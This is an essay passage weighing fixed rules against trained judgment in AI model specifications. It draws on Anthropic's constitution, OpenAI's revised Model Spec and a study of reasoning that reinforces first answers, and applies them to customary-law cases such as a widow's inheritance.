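Developers can also write fewer detailed rules and train models to use judgment. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which Tomašev and colleagues quote, says that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation". Judgment can take account of new situations and of considerations that a fixed rule leaves out, which would fix the main fault of the one-line bridewealth rule. Tomašev and colleagues think a document favouring judgment should, in principle, work better as circumstances change.

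OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The revision reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance and added a default on following relevant social norms. A new subsection covers how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants. These memories correspond to M in the model of changing values, so it matters how quickly they go out of date.

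The revision is a smaller step from rules to judgment than it may seem. Much of what OpenAI removed concerned style, and its firm safety boundaries remain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what a model should do in difficult cases. A model told to follow relevant social norms must still decide which ones are relevant, and with custom that is often difficult. If a widow's in-laws claim her house, the elders may apply one norm, her neighbours may follow another, and a statute may contradict both.

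A model's judgment can also be biased towards its first answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes tests of whether models' reasoning predictably strengthened the beliefs they started with, which should not happen if they weigh evidence properly. This happened in 51 of the 54 tests that used step-by-step reasoning, and the effect was worse on value-laden questions than in forecasting. If a model's first answer is the textbook rule on inheritance, thinking longer may only make it more confident. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have tested for the effect on questions of custom.

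Flexible judgment can also hide discretion. Kenyan officials liked fluid custom partly because it left decisions to them, and villagers in Uukwambi liked fixed fines because anyone could check them. People who object to a written principle can quote it, show whom it harms and demand a change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a related argument, calling for a clear public framework and for AI that more people can understand and help shape. A widow who gets a bad answer based on a model's judgment has no written principle to object to, and she can't tell whether the company intended the answer or the model picked it up from an old textbook.

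As with written custom, this is a strong argument for fixed, published rules on a few settled points, such as a rule to tell users plainly when the law forbids relatives to evict a widow. It is a weaker argument for a fixed rule on how many cattle to return when a marriage ends.

Researchers can at least test a model's judgment on such questions more thoroughly than anyone could test an elder's. They can give a chatbot Kemunto's case a thousand times and change one fact each time, which nobody could do in a Gusii court. They can tell the story as the husband and then as the wife, or move the family to another district, and publish how the answers differ. They would have to repeat the tests for every new model and ask people from the community which differences are justified.
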